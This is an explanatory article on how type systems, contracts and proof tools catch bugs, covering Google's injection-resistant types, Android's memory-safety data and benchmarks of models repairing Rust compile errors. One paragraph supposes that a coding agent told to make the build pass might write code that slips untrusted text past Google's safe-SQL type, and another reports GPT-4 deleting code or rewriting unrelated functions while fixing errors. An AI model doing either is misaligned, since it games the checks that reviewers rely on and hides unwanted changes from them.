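In the first line, the programmer requires the second argument to be a number `v` that is greater than 0 and at most the balance, and promises that the result is not negative. Flux then has two things to prove:

1. Inside the function, it assumes 0 < *v* ≤ *balance* and must show that *balance* − *v* ≥ 0.
2. At every call, it must show that the amount really is above 0 and at most the balance.

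Flux passes both questions to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas, such as those about whole numbers, can be true. It rejects `withdraw(300, 500)` because 500 is more than 300. If the amount comes from a user, its value is unknown when Flux checks the code, so Flux rejects the call until the programmer puts it inside `if 0 < pence && pence <= balance { ... }`. Within that branch, the solver can assume the condition is true. The finished program still compares the numbers at run time, and Flux guarantees that no call skips the comparison.

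This requires the programmer to write more annotations. If three functions pass the balance and the amount along before one of them calls `withdraw`, each of the three may need the condition in its own declaration. Solvers are also much better at sums and comparisons than at, say, products of two unknown numbers, so a true condition can fail the check and need rewriting.

### Google's types against injection

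The best production evidence for types of this kind comes from Google. Kern, a security engineer there, describes how the company used wrapper types, without a solver, to prevent injection attacks, in which data from a user runs as code.

Programs usually send instructions to a database as text in the language SQL. Here are two ways to look up a balance, written in Go:

```go
db.Query("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = ?", name)
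db.Query("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name + "'")
```

In the first line, the question mark is a placeholder, and the database treats the name only as data. The second line pastes the name into the instruction. If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the condition becomes true for every row, and the database returns everybody's balance. Kern explains that a run-time check cannot reliably tell the two apart because the finished text contains no record of where its parts came from.

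Google's solution is a wrapper type called `TrustedSqlString`. The database function accepts only this type, and the functions that build it accept only text written in the program's source code. Go's own type checker can enforce that restriction, while Java needs a small additional check. The second line above then does not compile, and the visitor's name can enter the query only through a placeholder.

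Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is the same problem in web pages. A site displays text from one visitor, and another visitor's browser runs it as code. Google's web frameworks use templates that automatically make inserted text harmless, and browser functions that might run a value as code accept only certain types. An earlier paper about one form of XSS, *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern), argues that decades of experience show inspection and testing alone do not eliminate the problem in complex web applications.

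Kern gives a general recipe for operations that are safe only if a certain condition holds, such as "this query contains no text from outside". Normally every programmer who uses such an operation must make sure the condition holds, which may depend on code far away. Kern instead makes the condition a property of a type. One small module creates all values of that type, experts check the module by hand, and the ordinary type checker checks the rest of the code. Google's build tools also block direct calls to the risky operation, with a list of exceptions that the experts manage. This lets a small security team support thousands of developers. According to Google's book on secure systems, the experts can also repair a newly discovered flaw in one or a few places.

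According to Kern, hundreds of complex web applications on these frameworks have together averaged less than one XSS report per year over several years. Google Photos, which used the frameworks from the beginning, has never had one. Across the hundreds of applications that use the safe database functions, nobody has reported an SQL injection in more than a decade.

These are the company's own figures, and they count only reported flaws. Kern gives no comparison group, and the templates, build rules and expert reviews account for part of the result. But SQL injection still ranks high on industry lists of dangerous weaknesses, so luck is an unlikely explanation for ten years without a report across hundreds of applications. Go's type checker has no rule about SQL, but it can still exclude injection if the database function accepts only the right type.

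Kern also shows how to defeat the scheme. A programmer could write a function that takes untrusted text and rebuilds it one character at a time from a table of constants. Every piece then comes from the source code, so the result compiles as a `TrustedSqlString`. Kern reports that this has not been a significant problem at Google, because such code is so obviously inappropriate that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. He designed the method for well-intentioned people who make mistakes, not for authors who may be malicious. It is not clear which group a coding agent belongs to. An agent told to make the build pass might write such a function without malicious intent, so the rule that experts review exceptions probably matters more when agents write the code.

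### Proving that a function does its job

The conditions so far exclude particular mistakes. To establish that a function does what it should, the programmer needs a specification, an exact statement of the right result. The standard notation, {*P*} *S* {*Q*}, goes back to a 1969 paper by the computer scientist Tony Hoare. It means that if condition *P* holds before the program runs the code *S*, condition *Q* holds afterwards. For the withdrawal:

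{0 < *pence* ≤ *balance*} *rest* := *balance* − *pence* {0 ≤ *rest* < *balance*}

Attached to a function, *P* and *Q* form a contract. The tool checks the body of the function against the contract once. At each call it checks that *P* holds and then relies on *Q*, so it never has to analyze the whole program at once. Dafny is a programming language with contracts built in:

```dafny
method Transfer(a: nat, b: nat, pence: nat)
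    returns (a2: nat, b2: nat)
  requires pence <= a
  ensures a2 == a - pence
  ensures b2 == b + pence
{
  a2 := a - pence;
  b2 := b + pence;
}
```

The type `nat` allows whole numbers from zero upwards. `requires` introduces *P*, `ensures` introduces *Q*, and Dafny compiles the method only if it can prove the contract. If a programmer or a model writes `b2 := b + a` by mistake, the proof fails.

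A reviewer who trusts Dafny can skip the body and read only the contract. That saves no reading here, because the contract is longer than the code. It saves more with a sorting function, where the body may be a hundred lines of fast, intricate code but the contract only requires the result to be in order and to contain the same elements as before.

But the contract has to be right. Suppose its author thinks only of preventing money from disappearing and writes `ensures a2 + b2 == a + b`. A method that leaves both balances unchanged satisfies this contract, and so does one that moves the customer's entire savings to the shop. Even the full contract above has a gap, because it treats the two balances as separate numbers. If somebody transfers 30 from an account with 100 back to itself, the surrounding program may read 100 twice, store 70 and then store 130. The account has gained 30, even though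 Dafny has proved the method correct.

The proof also has to be written. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified versions of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into specification, implementation and proof. Its example is linear search, which checks the items in a list in order until it finds the right one. To prove that the search is correct when it reports that the item is missing, the tool needs a statement that after *i* steps none of the first *i* items is the right one. This statement is called a loop invariant because it stays true on every pass through the loop. It has no effect on what the program does, but without it the solver often cannot complete the proof.

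Dafny works this way, and so does Verus, a tool for Rust code: the programmer adds hints, and an SMT solver fills in the rest. Lean is different. It has dependent types, which are types that can contain ordinary values, such as "a list of exactly *n* numbers". If a function joins a list of length *m* to one of length *n*, its type can require the result to have length *m* + *n*. A type in Lean can even be a mathematical statement, and its values are then proofs of that statement:

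```lean
def withdraw (balance pence : Nat) (h : pence ≤ balance) : Nat :=
  balance - pence
```

The third argument, `h`, is a proof that the amount is at most the balance, so a caller without one cannot call the function. Programmers normally build Lean proofs with a series of commands, which can take far longer than writing the program. But Lean can handle mathematics that no solver can handle alone, and its small kernel checks every finished proof.

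### Models that write proofs

Proofs used to be too expensive for most software because experts had to write them. Now a model can write them, and they can be strange or long-winded because the tool accepts only correct ones. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. "Vericoding" means turning a formal specification into verified code, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a description in ordinary language.

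| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The models were off-the-shelf, and about half of the 12,504 problems were new. The table is not a fair ranking of the languages, because each has a different number of problems and some sets may be harder than others. But the order is consistent with *AlgoVeri*, which found that the main obstacle in Dafny and Verus is writing annotations in the correct form, while in Lean it is searching for the proof. Models may also have seen less Verus than Dafny in training.

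These figures date from September 2025 and are probably too low for current models. Bursuc and colleagues report that success at pure Dafny verification rose from 68% to 96% within a year. They also found that adding an explanation in ordinary language to the formal specification did not significantly improve the results.

In all these tasks, somebody had already written the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists several benchmarks that test other parts of the work. In VERINA, a model has to produce the specification as well as the code and proof in Lean. In Dalek Bench, it completes or repairs Lean proofs inside an existing project. This is closer to ordinary engineering, where new code has to fit thousands of existing lines.

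The largest result so far concerns existing code. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal. One property is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The library is mostly in Rust, but no Rust type expresses a property like this. The agents worked on the machine code that the processor executes, so the proofs do not depend on the compiler being correct.

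The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs, which Lean's kernel checked mechanically. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification, and the verification took four weeks, whereas DeepMind's researchers say expert teams have historically needed years.

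The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both faulty versions insecure. This test was useful because a specification as weak as "no money may disappear" would have let faulty code through. Still, two bugs are a small sample. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover only a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library.

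### Matsakis on why types are not enough

Niko Matsakis (2026), one of Rust's long-standing designers, argues in an October post, *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, that Rust suits coding agents because its type system keeps them on track. In his experience, tests are too weak for this. An agent's program often does well on his first few tests, then fails the next one in a way he could not have imagined, and he discovers that the agent had missed the logic he wanted. Types rule out some of these failures in advance. As an example beyond simple type errors, he mentions that Rust programmers never have to close a network connection by hand, because it closes when its owner goes out of scope.

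Matsakis quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who wrote in January 2026 that Rust is perfect for agents because a program that compiles is approximately correct. Matsakis sees some truth in this but considers type systems "not enough either". In a variation on Dijkstra's remark about tests, he writes that type systems "can show the absence of bugs, but not the presence of correctness". For example, even with `Payer`, `Payee` and `Session` in place, a program can still use the `Transfer` method to send the right person the wrong amount.

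Tratt is more sceptical and sees little evidence that languages make a profound difference, since people have written plenty of good software in "bad" languages and bad software in "good" ones. Both men work on programming languages for a living and admit that this biases them. Neither post rests on measurements, so both are informed opinions about what agents need.

For Rust itself, Matsakis wants to "double down" on the idea that code works if it compiles, according to *85*, an issue of the newsletter Rust Trends (Peters, 2026). He would accept somewhat more verbose code to make details visible, such as explicit calls to `clone` wherever a program copies data. In April he had announced a tool that lets Rust library authors supply instructions for agents and installs them automatically in every project that uses the library. In that post, *Symposium* (2026), he also asks for a way for library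 authors to add their own error messages and checks. A database library could then include a rule like Google's, and every project that uses the library would get it.

Matsakis expects tools such as Lean and Verus to become much more common, but his post *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026) describes several obstacles. Somebody has to write the statements that the agent proves. One of his projects at Amazon counts how much memory groups of servers use and attributes it to the software libraries they depend on. If newer libraries have replaced an old one, perhaps through several steps, the program must count a group that uses the old one under every library along those steps, but only once where two routes meet. The idea is simple, but the exact formula is tedious to write, and he thinks programmers will leave it to agents. Other requirements, such as the rule that a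 warning must be "prominent", have no formula. Proofs also take time, and he expects people to skip them when a mistake would do too little harm to justify that time. A team that is still working out what it wants can also lose time by making everything exact too early.

His alternative is an experimental tool, Habeas Codicem, for requirements that nobody has formalized. For each requirement, the agent must write a file that explains why the code satisfies it and lists the functions and tests the explanation relies on. An automatic check fails if the file is missing or if any of the listed code has changed since. Other agents can later review the explanations for errors.

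This takes much less work than a proof but gives much weaker assurance. The automatic check can confirm that an explanation exists and refers to the current code, but not that the explanation is true. If the agent misunderstood the requirement when it wrote the code, it may well repeat the mistake in the file.

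## How many bugs have these languages prevented in production software?

Memory-safe languages have probably prevented thousands of memory errors in Android alone. Google, which develops Android, has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust. At the rate it reports for its C and C++ code, that many lines would contain about 5,000. For bugs of every kind, the effect of types is much smaller and harder to measure. The best estimate is that a type checker would have caught about 15% of the bugs in a sample from JavaScript projects.

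### The 70% figure

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. Software makers and researchers list known vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). According to Microsoft's *What if we could eliminate an entire class of vulnerabilities* (2019), memory errors account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which the company assigns a CVE number each year. In a follow-up post, Microsoft (2019) adds that the share stayed this high despite intense code review, training and tools that search source code for mistakes.

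The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, found the same percentage. Chromium's *Memory safety* describes their analysis of 912 high- or critical-severity security bugs since 2015. About 70%, or roughly 640, were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free bugs.

Microsoft's percentage is based on all vulnerabilities with a CVE number, while Chromium's is based only on serious ones. Both may also be somewhat higher than the true share of memory errors among vulnerabilities in the code, because security researchers find many bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and waiting for it to crash. Memory errors often cause crashes, but a missing permission check does not.

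Even with an exact figure, we would not know what happens when a team changes languages. The programmers might make other mistakes instead, or put so much code in unsafe blocks that the switch makes little difference. To find out, somebody has to switch a large code base and count the bugs.

### Android's falling numbers

Google's Android team began prioritising memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, when memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24%, according to Google (2024). In November 2025, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that it had dropped below 20% for the first time.

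The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell along with their share, from 223 in 2019, according to The Hacker News, to about 36 in 2024, which Google extrapolated from the 27 it had counted by September. Dividing each year's count by that year's share gives a total of about 293 vulnerabilities in 2019 and 150 in 2024. So memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by more than 80% while other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114, and both changes lowered the share.

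These totals come from rounded percentages, but they provide a rough comparison group. If researchers had lost interest in Android, or if Google's programmers had become more careful in general, the number of other vulnerabilities should have fallen too.

Rust is only partly responsible for these results. Android's memory-safe languages also include Java and Kotlin, and Google says it worked on the safety of its existing C and C++ code during the same years. That work may be why the results were better than Google's simulation had predicted.

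### Vulnerabilities thin out as code ages

Google got these results by writing new Android code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone except for bug fixes. This works because vulnerabilities are concentrated in recent code. Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues collected 5,914 CVE entries from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium. They used each project's version history to estimate when programmers had introduced and fixed each bug. For 1,171 entries they had reliable records of when the bug was introduced, which they also used to test the estimates. Vulnerabilities lasted 1,501 days on average, or about four years, but about two years in Chromium and seven in the encryption library OpenSSL.

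The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, the pattern familiar from radioactive decay. In each year, people find and fix about the same fraction of the vulnerabilities that are left. If *L* is the average lifetime, the share that remains after *t* years is

*e*^(−*t*/*L*)

With a vulnerability lifetime *L* of 4.1 years, 30% of the original vulnerabilities remain after five years, so five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer per line than new code. Google has seen shorter lifetimes in Android and Chromium. With *L* = 2.5 years, 13.5% remain after five years, so the old code has 7.4 times fewer per line.

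A simple example shows what this means for a team that has to decide which code to move to Rust. Suppose the team has added the same amount of C++ every year for 20 years, and each year's code started with the same number of vulnerabilities:

| Part of the code base | Share of the lines | Share of remaining vulnerabilities, *L* = 2.5 years | Share of remaining vulnerabilities, *L* = 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
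| Written in the last year | 5% | 33% | 22% |
| Written more than ten years ago | 50% | 2% | 8% |

Translating the oldest half of its program removes 2% to 8% of the team's vulnerabilities. Writing only the last year's code in Rust would have avoided 22% to 33%, with a tenth of the lines. Google likewise concludes, in a passage that Cybersecurity Dive quotes, that the returns on rewrites diminish as the code gets older.

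Google also simulated moving new code to memory-safe languages gradually over ten years, in a code base that doubles in size every six years and where vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average. The amount of unsafe code keeps growing during the transition, yet the number of memory vulnerabilities falls sharply, because old code loses vulnerabilities faster than the shrinking amount of new unsafe code adds them.

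Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt that bugs go unfound in old code just because nobody looks there. They don't believe that people search old code and even older code very differently. They also found that in Firefox, Chromium, Linux and the web server httpd, the vulnerabilities that people fixed had existed for less time than the average line of code. This suggests that some old code has matured.

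Still, some bugs survive for a very long time. Four of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities in the data with reliable start dates were in Linux, and each had lasted about 13 years. Researchers found two of them by fuzzing USB drivers that others had already fuzzed. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk*, the worst flaw in Android's security update of November 2026 was a buffer overflow in a C++ file with a copyright notice from 2017, though it is unclear when the flaw entered the file. The half-life is an average from years when mostly people and fuzzers searched for bugs. If new tools make it easy to search old code thoroughly, many more old vulnerabilities may turn up at once.

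Ageing also doesn't help a project that keeps adding new vulnerabilities, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that the projects were introducing fewer of them over time. The arrival of modern fuzzing tools around 2016 didn't noticeably shorten the lifetimes of memory vulnerabilities in Linux either, although those tools find thousands of bugs that never get a CVE number.

### One near-miss in 5 million lines

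The one potential vulnerability in Android's Rust code was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes AVIF images. A mistake in unsafe Rust allowed the library to write past the end of a buffer. The Hacker News gives the severity of the bug (CVE-2025-48530) as 8.1 out of 10, because an attacker might have been able to run code on the phone remotely. Google fixed the bug before it reached a public release.

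The compiler could not catch this mistake, but Android's standard memory allocator, Scudo, provided another defence. It places inaccessible stretches of memory called guard pages around large blocks. The overflow ran into a guard page and crashed the program instead of silently corrupting other data. According to Vander Stoep, this made the bug impossible to exploit and helped Google identify it. Not every Android phone uses Scudo, but Google is working with manufacturers to make it mandatory.

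Vander Stoep uses the bug to estimate a density of 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines (one in 5 million). He gives a historical density of about 1,000 per million lines for C and C++, which is 5,000 times as high, although Google claims only "more than 1000x".

Google was right to be cautious, since a ratio based on a single bug is very uncertain. It is still hard to make the difference disappear:

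| Assumption | Vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust | How many times lower than C and C++ |
|---|---|---|
| One vulnerability in 5 million lines | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| Google was lucky, and 5.6 would be typical | 1.1 | 900 |
| Google has found only a third of them so far | 0.6 | 1,700 |
| Both of the above | 3.3 | 300 |
| One vulnerability, counting only the unsafe code | 5 | 200 |

The 5.6 in the second row is the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval for one observed random event. The third row allows for the Rust code being young, which has given people less time to find its bugs. If a typical line is 20 months old and vulnerabilities last 4.1 years on average, about a third of them would have been found by now. The Rust code's age therefore explains a roughly threefold difference, but not one in the thousands.

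In the last row, I attribute the bug to the 4% of Android's Rust code that is inside unsafe blocks, about 200,000 lines. If those lines had the same vulnerability density as C and C++, they alone would contain 200 vulnerabilities.

Vander Stoep doesn't know for certain why the real number is so much lower. He points out that an unsafe block leaves most of Rust's checks on, that programmers usually keep unsafe code in small modules, and that reviewers check it more closely. But a count of one also depends on how thoroughly people have searched, and AI agents have recently found many defects in unsafe Rust.

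The figure for C and C++ is also hard to assess, because Vander Stoep does not explain how Google calculated it. Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024, so Android almost certainly has more than 5 million lines of C and C++. At 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines, that code would have contained over 5,000. Reporting that many at the 2019 rate of 223 a year would take more than 22 years, longer than Android phones have existed. Google's figure probably either includes bugs that it fixed before release or comes from code with unusually many bugs. The figure is also historical, and programmers who start a C++ module today have better tools. But even if new C++ code had only 100 vulnerabilities per million lines, the ratio would still be 500.

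Google also didn't choose at random which parts of Android to write in Rust, and this could bias the comparison in either direction. Teams may pick Rust for new, self-contained components that are easier to get right. But Google has also deliberately used Rust for risky code, such as firmware and code that reads untrusted files, where C++ would probably have had more vulnerabilities than average.

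Google has continued to expand its use of Rust. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* reports that Google announced in April 2026 that the modem in its Pixel 10 phones would use Rust to read replies from DNS, the internet's address system. The density figures from November 2025 appear to be the most recent.

### Faster reviews and fewer rollbacks

Vander Stoep also reports that Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend about 25% less time in code review. Medium and large Rust changes are rolled back about a quarter as often as C++ ones. A rollback removes a change after the team has accepted it, usually because it broke something.

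These numbers matter because they cover more than memory errors. Teams also roll back changes for other bugs, such as showing the wrong screen. The numbers cover human review time too, which coding agents have made scarcer.

To make the comparison fair, Google compared only changes of similar size and included only those by Android's own developers. Many of these developers write both languages, so the Rust group does not consist of a few unusually skilled enthusiasts. Google also looked at the figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 separately. If early enthusiasm had caused the low rollback rate, the rate should have risen as more people started to use Rust, but it kept falling.

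These steps do not make up for the lack of random assignment. A C++ change often modifies an old component that many others depend on, while a Rust change is more likely to affect a recent one. The older component is harder to change safely in any language, and controlling for the size of the change and the programmer does not correct for that. Vander Stoep also gives no absolute rollback rates, so the difference could be a drop from 8% to 2%, which would save a team a lot of work, or from 0.4% to 0.1%, which would be barely noticeable. The figures make it unlikely that Rust slows Android's developers down during review, but they are weaker evidence that Rust itself makes changes four times as reliable.

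### What ordinary type checkers catch

Most programmers choosing between typed and untyped languages face a choice like TypeScript or JavaScript, rather than Rust or C++. TypeScript is Microsoft's version of JavaScript with static types. Both TypeScript and JavaScript are memory-safe, so any benefit of TypeScript has to come from ordinary type checking.

In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) tested whether type checkers would have caught JavaScript bugs that developers had already fixed. They took the code from just before each fix, added types by hand, and ran TypeScript and Flow, a similar type checker from Facebook, to see whether either reported the bug.

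The researchers tried not to overstate how many bugs the type checkers could detect. According to the project page at University College London, they used the type `any`, which switches off checking for a variable, wherever the right type was hard to work out. They counted a bug as detectable only if the checker reported an error within the lines that the developers later changed. If the researchers ran out of time on a bug, they counted it as undetectable.

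In their conference slides, Gao and colleagues give 15% as the central finding for each of the two checkers. The blogger jpluimers (2019) links to their data in *On the Effectiveness of Static Typing in Detecting Public Bugs*. The data covers 400 bugs, including 22 that the assessors disagreed on, so 15% is about 60 bugs, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way.

The study could understate the benefit, because it includes only bugs that programmers had committed to a shared code base, and a type checker also catches mistakes before that point. It could also overstate the benefit, because the researchers knew where each bug was when they added the types. A programmer who didn't know might have written `any` there, and the checker would have missed the bug.

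The Morning Paper's *To type or not to type* quotes a practitioner who calls a 10% reduction in committed bugs a "no-brainer" unless it doubles development time. Even a 15% reduction, though, would help a reviewer only a little. It would cut 500 defects to 425, but if the volume of code grew by a fifth at the same defect rate, the reviewer would have 510 to find.

*A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* (Ray et al., 2014) analysed 729 projects in 17 languages on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Ray and colleagues searched the descriptions of code changes for words such as "bug" and "fix", compared how often such changes occurred in each language, and found a modest advantage for static typing.

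Berger and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis and could not reproduce most of it. Some of the data was wrong. For example, the original study had counted translation files as TypeScript programs because the names of both end in `.ts`. When Berger and colleagues had programmers check a sample of the supposed bug fixes, about a third were not bug fixes. After they corrected the data and the statistics, only four languages still had a significant association with defects, and the effects were tiny. Types could still have a modest effect, but this method is too crude to detect one, since projects in different languages also differ in their purpose, age and programmers.

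Controlled experiments avoid this problem by assigning the language at random. Fischer and Hanenberg (2015) had programmers solve tasks in JavaScript or TypeScript, with or without code completion, the editor feature that suggests how to finish a line. Types improve these suggestions, so better code completion might have explained any advantage of TypeScript. The programmers were considerably faster with TypeScript, while code completion made little difference. It Will Never Work in Theory's *To Type or Not to Type* (2021) therefore concludes that any effect of static typing comes from the typing itself. But the experiment measured how long people took on small tasks with unfamiliar libraries, which is weak evidence about how many bugs remain in a large program.

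In an experiment by Hanenberg and colleagues (2014), static types helped people fix type errors and use undocumented code, but did not help them fix errors in a program's logic.

### Why the two effects differ so much

Rust's rules exclude a narrow class of mistakes almost completely, and that class contains most of the serious vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. If a hypothetical program has 1,000 bugs, of which 20 are vulnerabilities and 14 of those are memory errors, a language that prevents the 14 removes 70% of the vulnerabilities but only 1.4% of the bugs. In practice the share of bugs removed would be higher because, as the Chromium developers note, many of their ordinary crashes have the same causes as their security bugs. Still, a study that counts all bugs equally could easily miss the large drop in vulnerabilities.

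The comparison languages, C++ and JavaScript, also differ in how easily tests expose their bugs. Tests often miss memory errors in C++, as in the `scores` example. JavaScript often stops with an error when it reaches a faulty operation, so a test that runs the faulty line will often reveal the bug without a type checker. The added benefit of a type checker for JavaScript is therefore limited to bugs that the tests have missed.

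Memory errors are also easier to count, because a security team that investigates a vulnerability normally records the type of error, such as a use-after-free or a missing permission check. Ray and colleagues, by contrast, had to guess from a few words whether a change fixed a bug at all.

The result for memory errors should also hold for generated code if the model writes only safe Rust. The 15% figure is less certain to hold, because it depends on the kinds of mistakes the programmer tends to make. Gao and colleagues studied human mistakes from before 2017. The same type checker would help less with a model whose code rarely mixes up text and numbers but often does something other than what was asked.

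## Can a model repair its code from compiler errors?

Models can repair most of their compile errors once they see the compiler's messages. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev et al., 2026) tested seven recent models on Rust tasks with and without this feedback. On average, the feedback reduced the share of outputs that failed to compile from 66% to 21% and raised the share that passed the tests from 26% to 60%. About a fifth of the outputs with feedback compiled but failed the tests.

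### The loop and one error message

A model writes code, and another program runs the compiler on it. If the compiler reports errors, the model reads them and revises the code. This repeats until the code compiles or the attempts run out.

Suppose a model has to write a function that removes an eight-byte header from a log entry, a task adapted from an example by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, and produces this:

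```rust
fn describe(entry: &mut String) -> String {
    let header = &entry[..8];
    entry.drain(..8);
    let urgent = header.starts_with("URGENT");
    format!("{urgent}: {entry}")
}
```

`header` refers to the first eight bytes of the entry. The third line deletes them, and the fourth tries to read them. This is the same conflict as in the `scores` example, and the compiler's message looks roughly like this:

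```
error[E0502]: cannot borrow `*entry` as mutable because
              it is also borrowed as immutable
2 |     let header = &entry[..8];
  |                   ----- immutable borrow occurs here
3 |     entry.drain(..8);
  |     ^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^ mutable borrow occurs here
4 |     let urgent = header.starts_with("URGENT");
  |                  ------ immutable borrow later used here
```

The three marked lines suggest two repairs. The model can move the deletion below line 4, or copy the header in line 2 by writing `entry[..8].to_string()`, so that `header` no longer depends on the entry. The repaired version in the paper copies the header.

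Ordinary Python text doesn't allow this mistake, because taking part of a text copies it. But Python also has `memoryview`, which refers to bytes without copying them. If `entry` is a modifiable array of bytes, the same plan fails on the second line:

```python
header = memoryview(entry)[:8]
del entry[:8]
```

Python stops with `BufferError: Existing exports of data: object cannot be re-sized`. The error report includes the line that failed and the calls that led to it, but not the line that created `header`, which may be in another file. Python produces this report only when the faulty line runs, so the loop needs a test that reaches it. In *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of generated code in several languages, many Python programs failed at run time because of mistakes as trivial as missing imports or misplaced variables, which the compilers of the other languages would have caught.

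One advantage of run-time errors is that they can include actual values. When a Rust program panics because a position is out of range, the message gives both the position and the length of the list.

### RustAssistant

*Fixing Rust Compilation Errors using LLMs* (Deligiannis and Mehrotra, 2023) describes RustAssistant, an early repair loop from Microsoft Research that appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025. RustAssistant picks one compile error and sends the model the error message and 50 lines of code on either side of each location listed in the message. It then applies the model's patch and compiles again.

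A patch often causes new errors. In one example, a function returned a reference to data behind a lock, and the reference would have outlasted the lock. GPT-4 changed the function to return an `Arc`, a pointer that lets several owners share a value, but the table that stored the data was still declared to hold plain values. The compiler reported the mismatch, and GPT-4 corrected the declaration in a second patch.

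RustAssistant therefore groups the original error with any errors that the patches cause, and works on the group until no errors remain. If the errors stop changing, or the group has contained more than 100 different errors, RustAssistant restores the earlier code and moves on to the next error. Without this grouping, the older model GPT-3.5 fixed 5% of the errors in real projects instead of 45%, because the tool got stuck on one error and kept adding changes that caused more.

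The best model, GPT-4, achieved these results when RustAssistant asked for five suggestions at each step and kept the one that left the fewest errors:

| Test set | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 270 small programs, each with a different error code | Compiles and passes a test | 93% |
| 50 programs from questions on Stack Overflow | Compiles and passes a test | 72% |
| 182 faulty commits from 100 popular Rust libraries | Compiles | 74% |

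With a single suggestion per step, the Stack Overflow figure was 74%. The commits had no tests to show whether a repair was right, so the researchers read all 134 repaired commits. They judged that nine of the repairs, or 7%, changed what the program does. In a few of these, GPT-4 had removed code or rewritten unrelated functions.

### Repairs in whole projects

A coding agent has to find the relevant code in a project as well as fix single errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents*, Xiang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 34 Rust projects and tested agents on them. The agents had to change the code so that it passed tests they could not see. The best existing agent, OpenHands with the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, resolved 21.2% of the issues.

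This model dates from early 2025, so the percentage is probably far too low for current models, and the reasons for failure are more useful. OpenHands ran into about three compile errors per task. According to the study, most of the agents' compile errors occurred because the agents misunderstood how the parts of a project fit together or broke Rust's strict rules about types and traits. These two problems also limited how many tasks the agents could resolve. In 44.5% of the tasks, OpenHands could not reproduce the reported problem with a test. Of the failures of this kind that the researchers examined, 52.5% came from wrongly configured dependencies, 35.5% from tests that did not exercise the problem, and only 12% from tests that didn't compile. Xiang and colleagues then built their own agent, RustForger, which sets up a separate workspace for tests and can record what the program does while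 it runs. It resolved 28.6% of the tasks with the same model.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues used newer models and tested the effect of compiler messages directly. In one task, the models translated C libraries into Rust. In the other, they wrote small tools that used a library function that had recently changed, so what they had learned in training was often out of date. The models could revise their code up to 20 times in the first task and 15 in the second.

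| Model | Translation: fails to compile, without → with feedback | Changed library: fails to compile, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% → 7.5% | 51.7% → 6.7% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 46.1% → 3.9% | 65.0% → 13.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 85.5% → 36.0% | 90.0% → 43.3% |

The second task shows that the compiler can supply facts a model lacks. If a function now takes three arguments instead of two, the model doesn't need to have seen the new version, because the error message contains the number. But the feedback added an average of 233 seconds per output, which made the whole process nearly four times as long.

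### Which errors persist

The evidence is mixed on whether ownership errors are the most common Rust errors and whether they are the hardest to repair. One might expect both, because the ownership rules are Rust's most unusual feature.

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, sorted 86,726 failed programs in C, C++, Java and Rust by type of error. The programs were solutions to programming-contest problems, mostly by small or older models. Ownership and lifetime errors made up 16.7% of the Rust compile errors, while type mismatches made up 43.4%. In a part of the data where the models had up to two chances to revise their code, the errors developed like this:

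| Error | Still present | Gone, but tests fail | All tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Ownership or lifetime | 33.6% | 53.5% | 12.9% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |

Ownership errors were therefore about as persistent as type mismatches, and more persistent than missing imports. The comparison is rough because the row for type mismatches combines all four languages, and only Rust has ownership errors. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the differences to how much code a repair involves. Fixing a missing import takes one line, but to correct a type, the model has to work out how the rest of the program uses the value. The same reasoning applies to many ownership errors, as in the `Arc` example.

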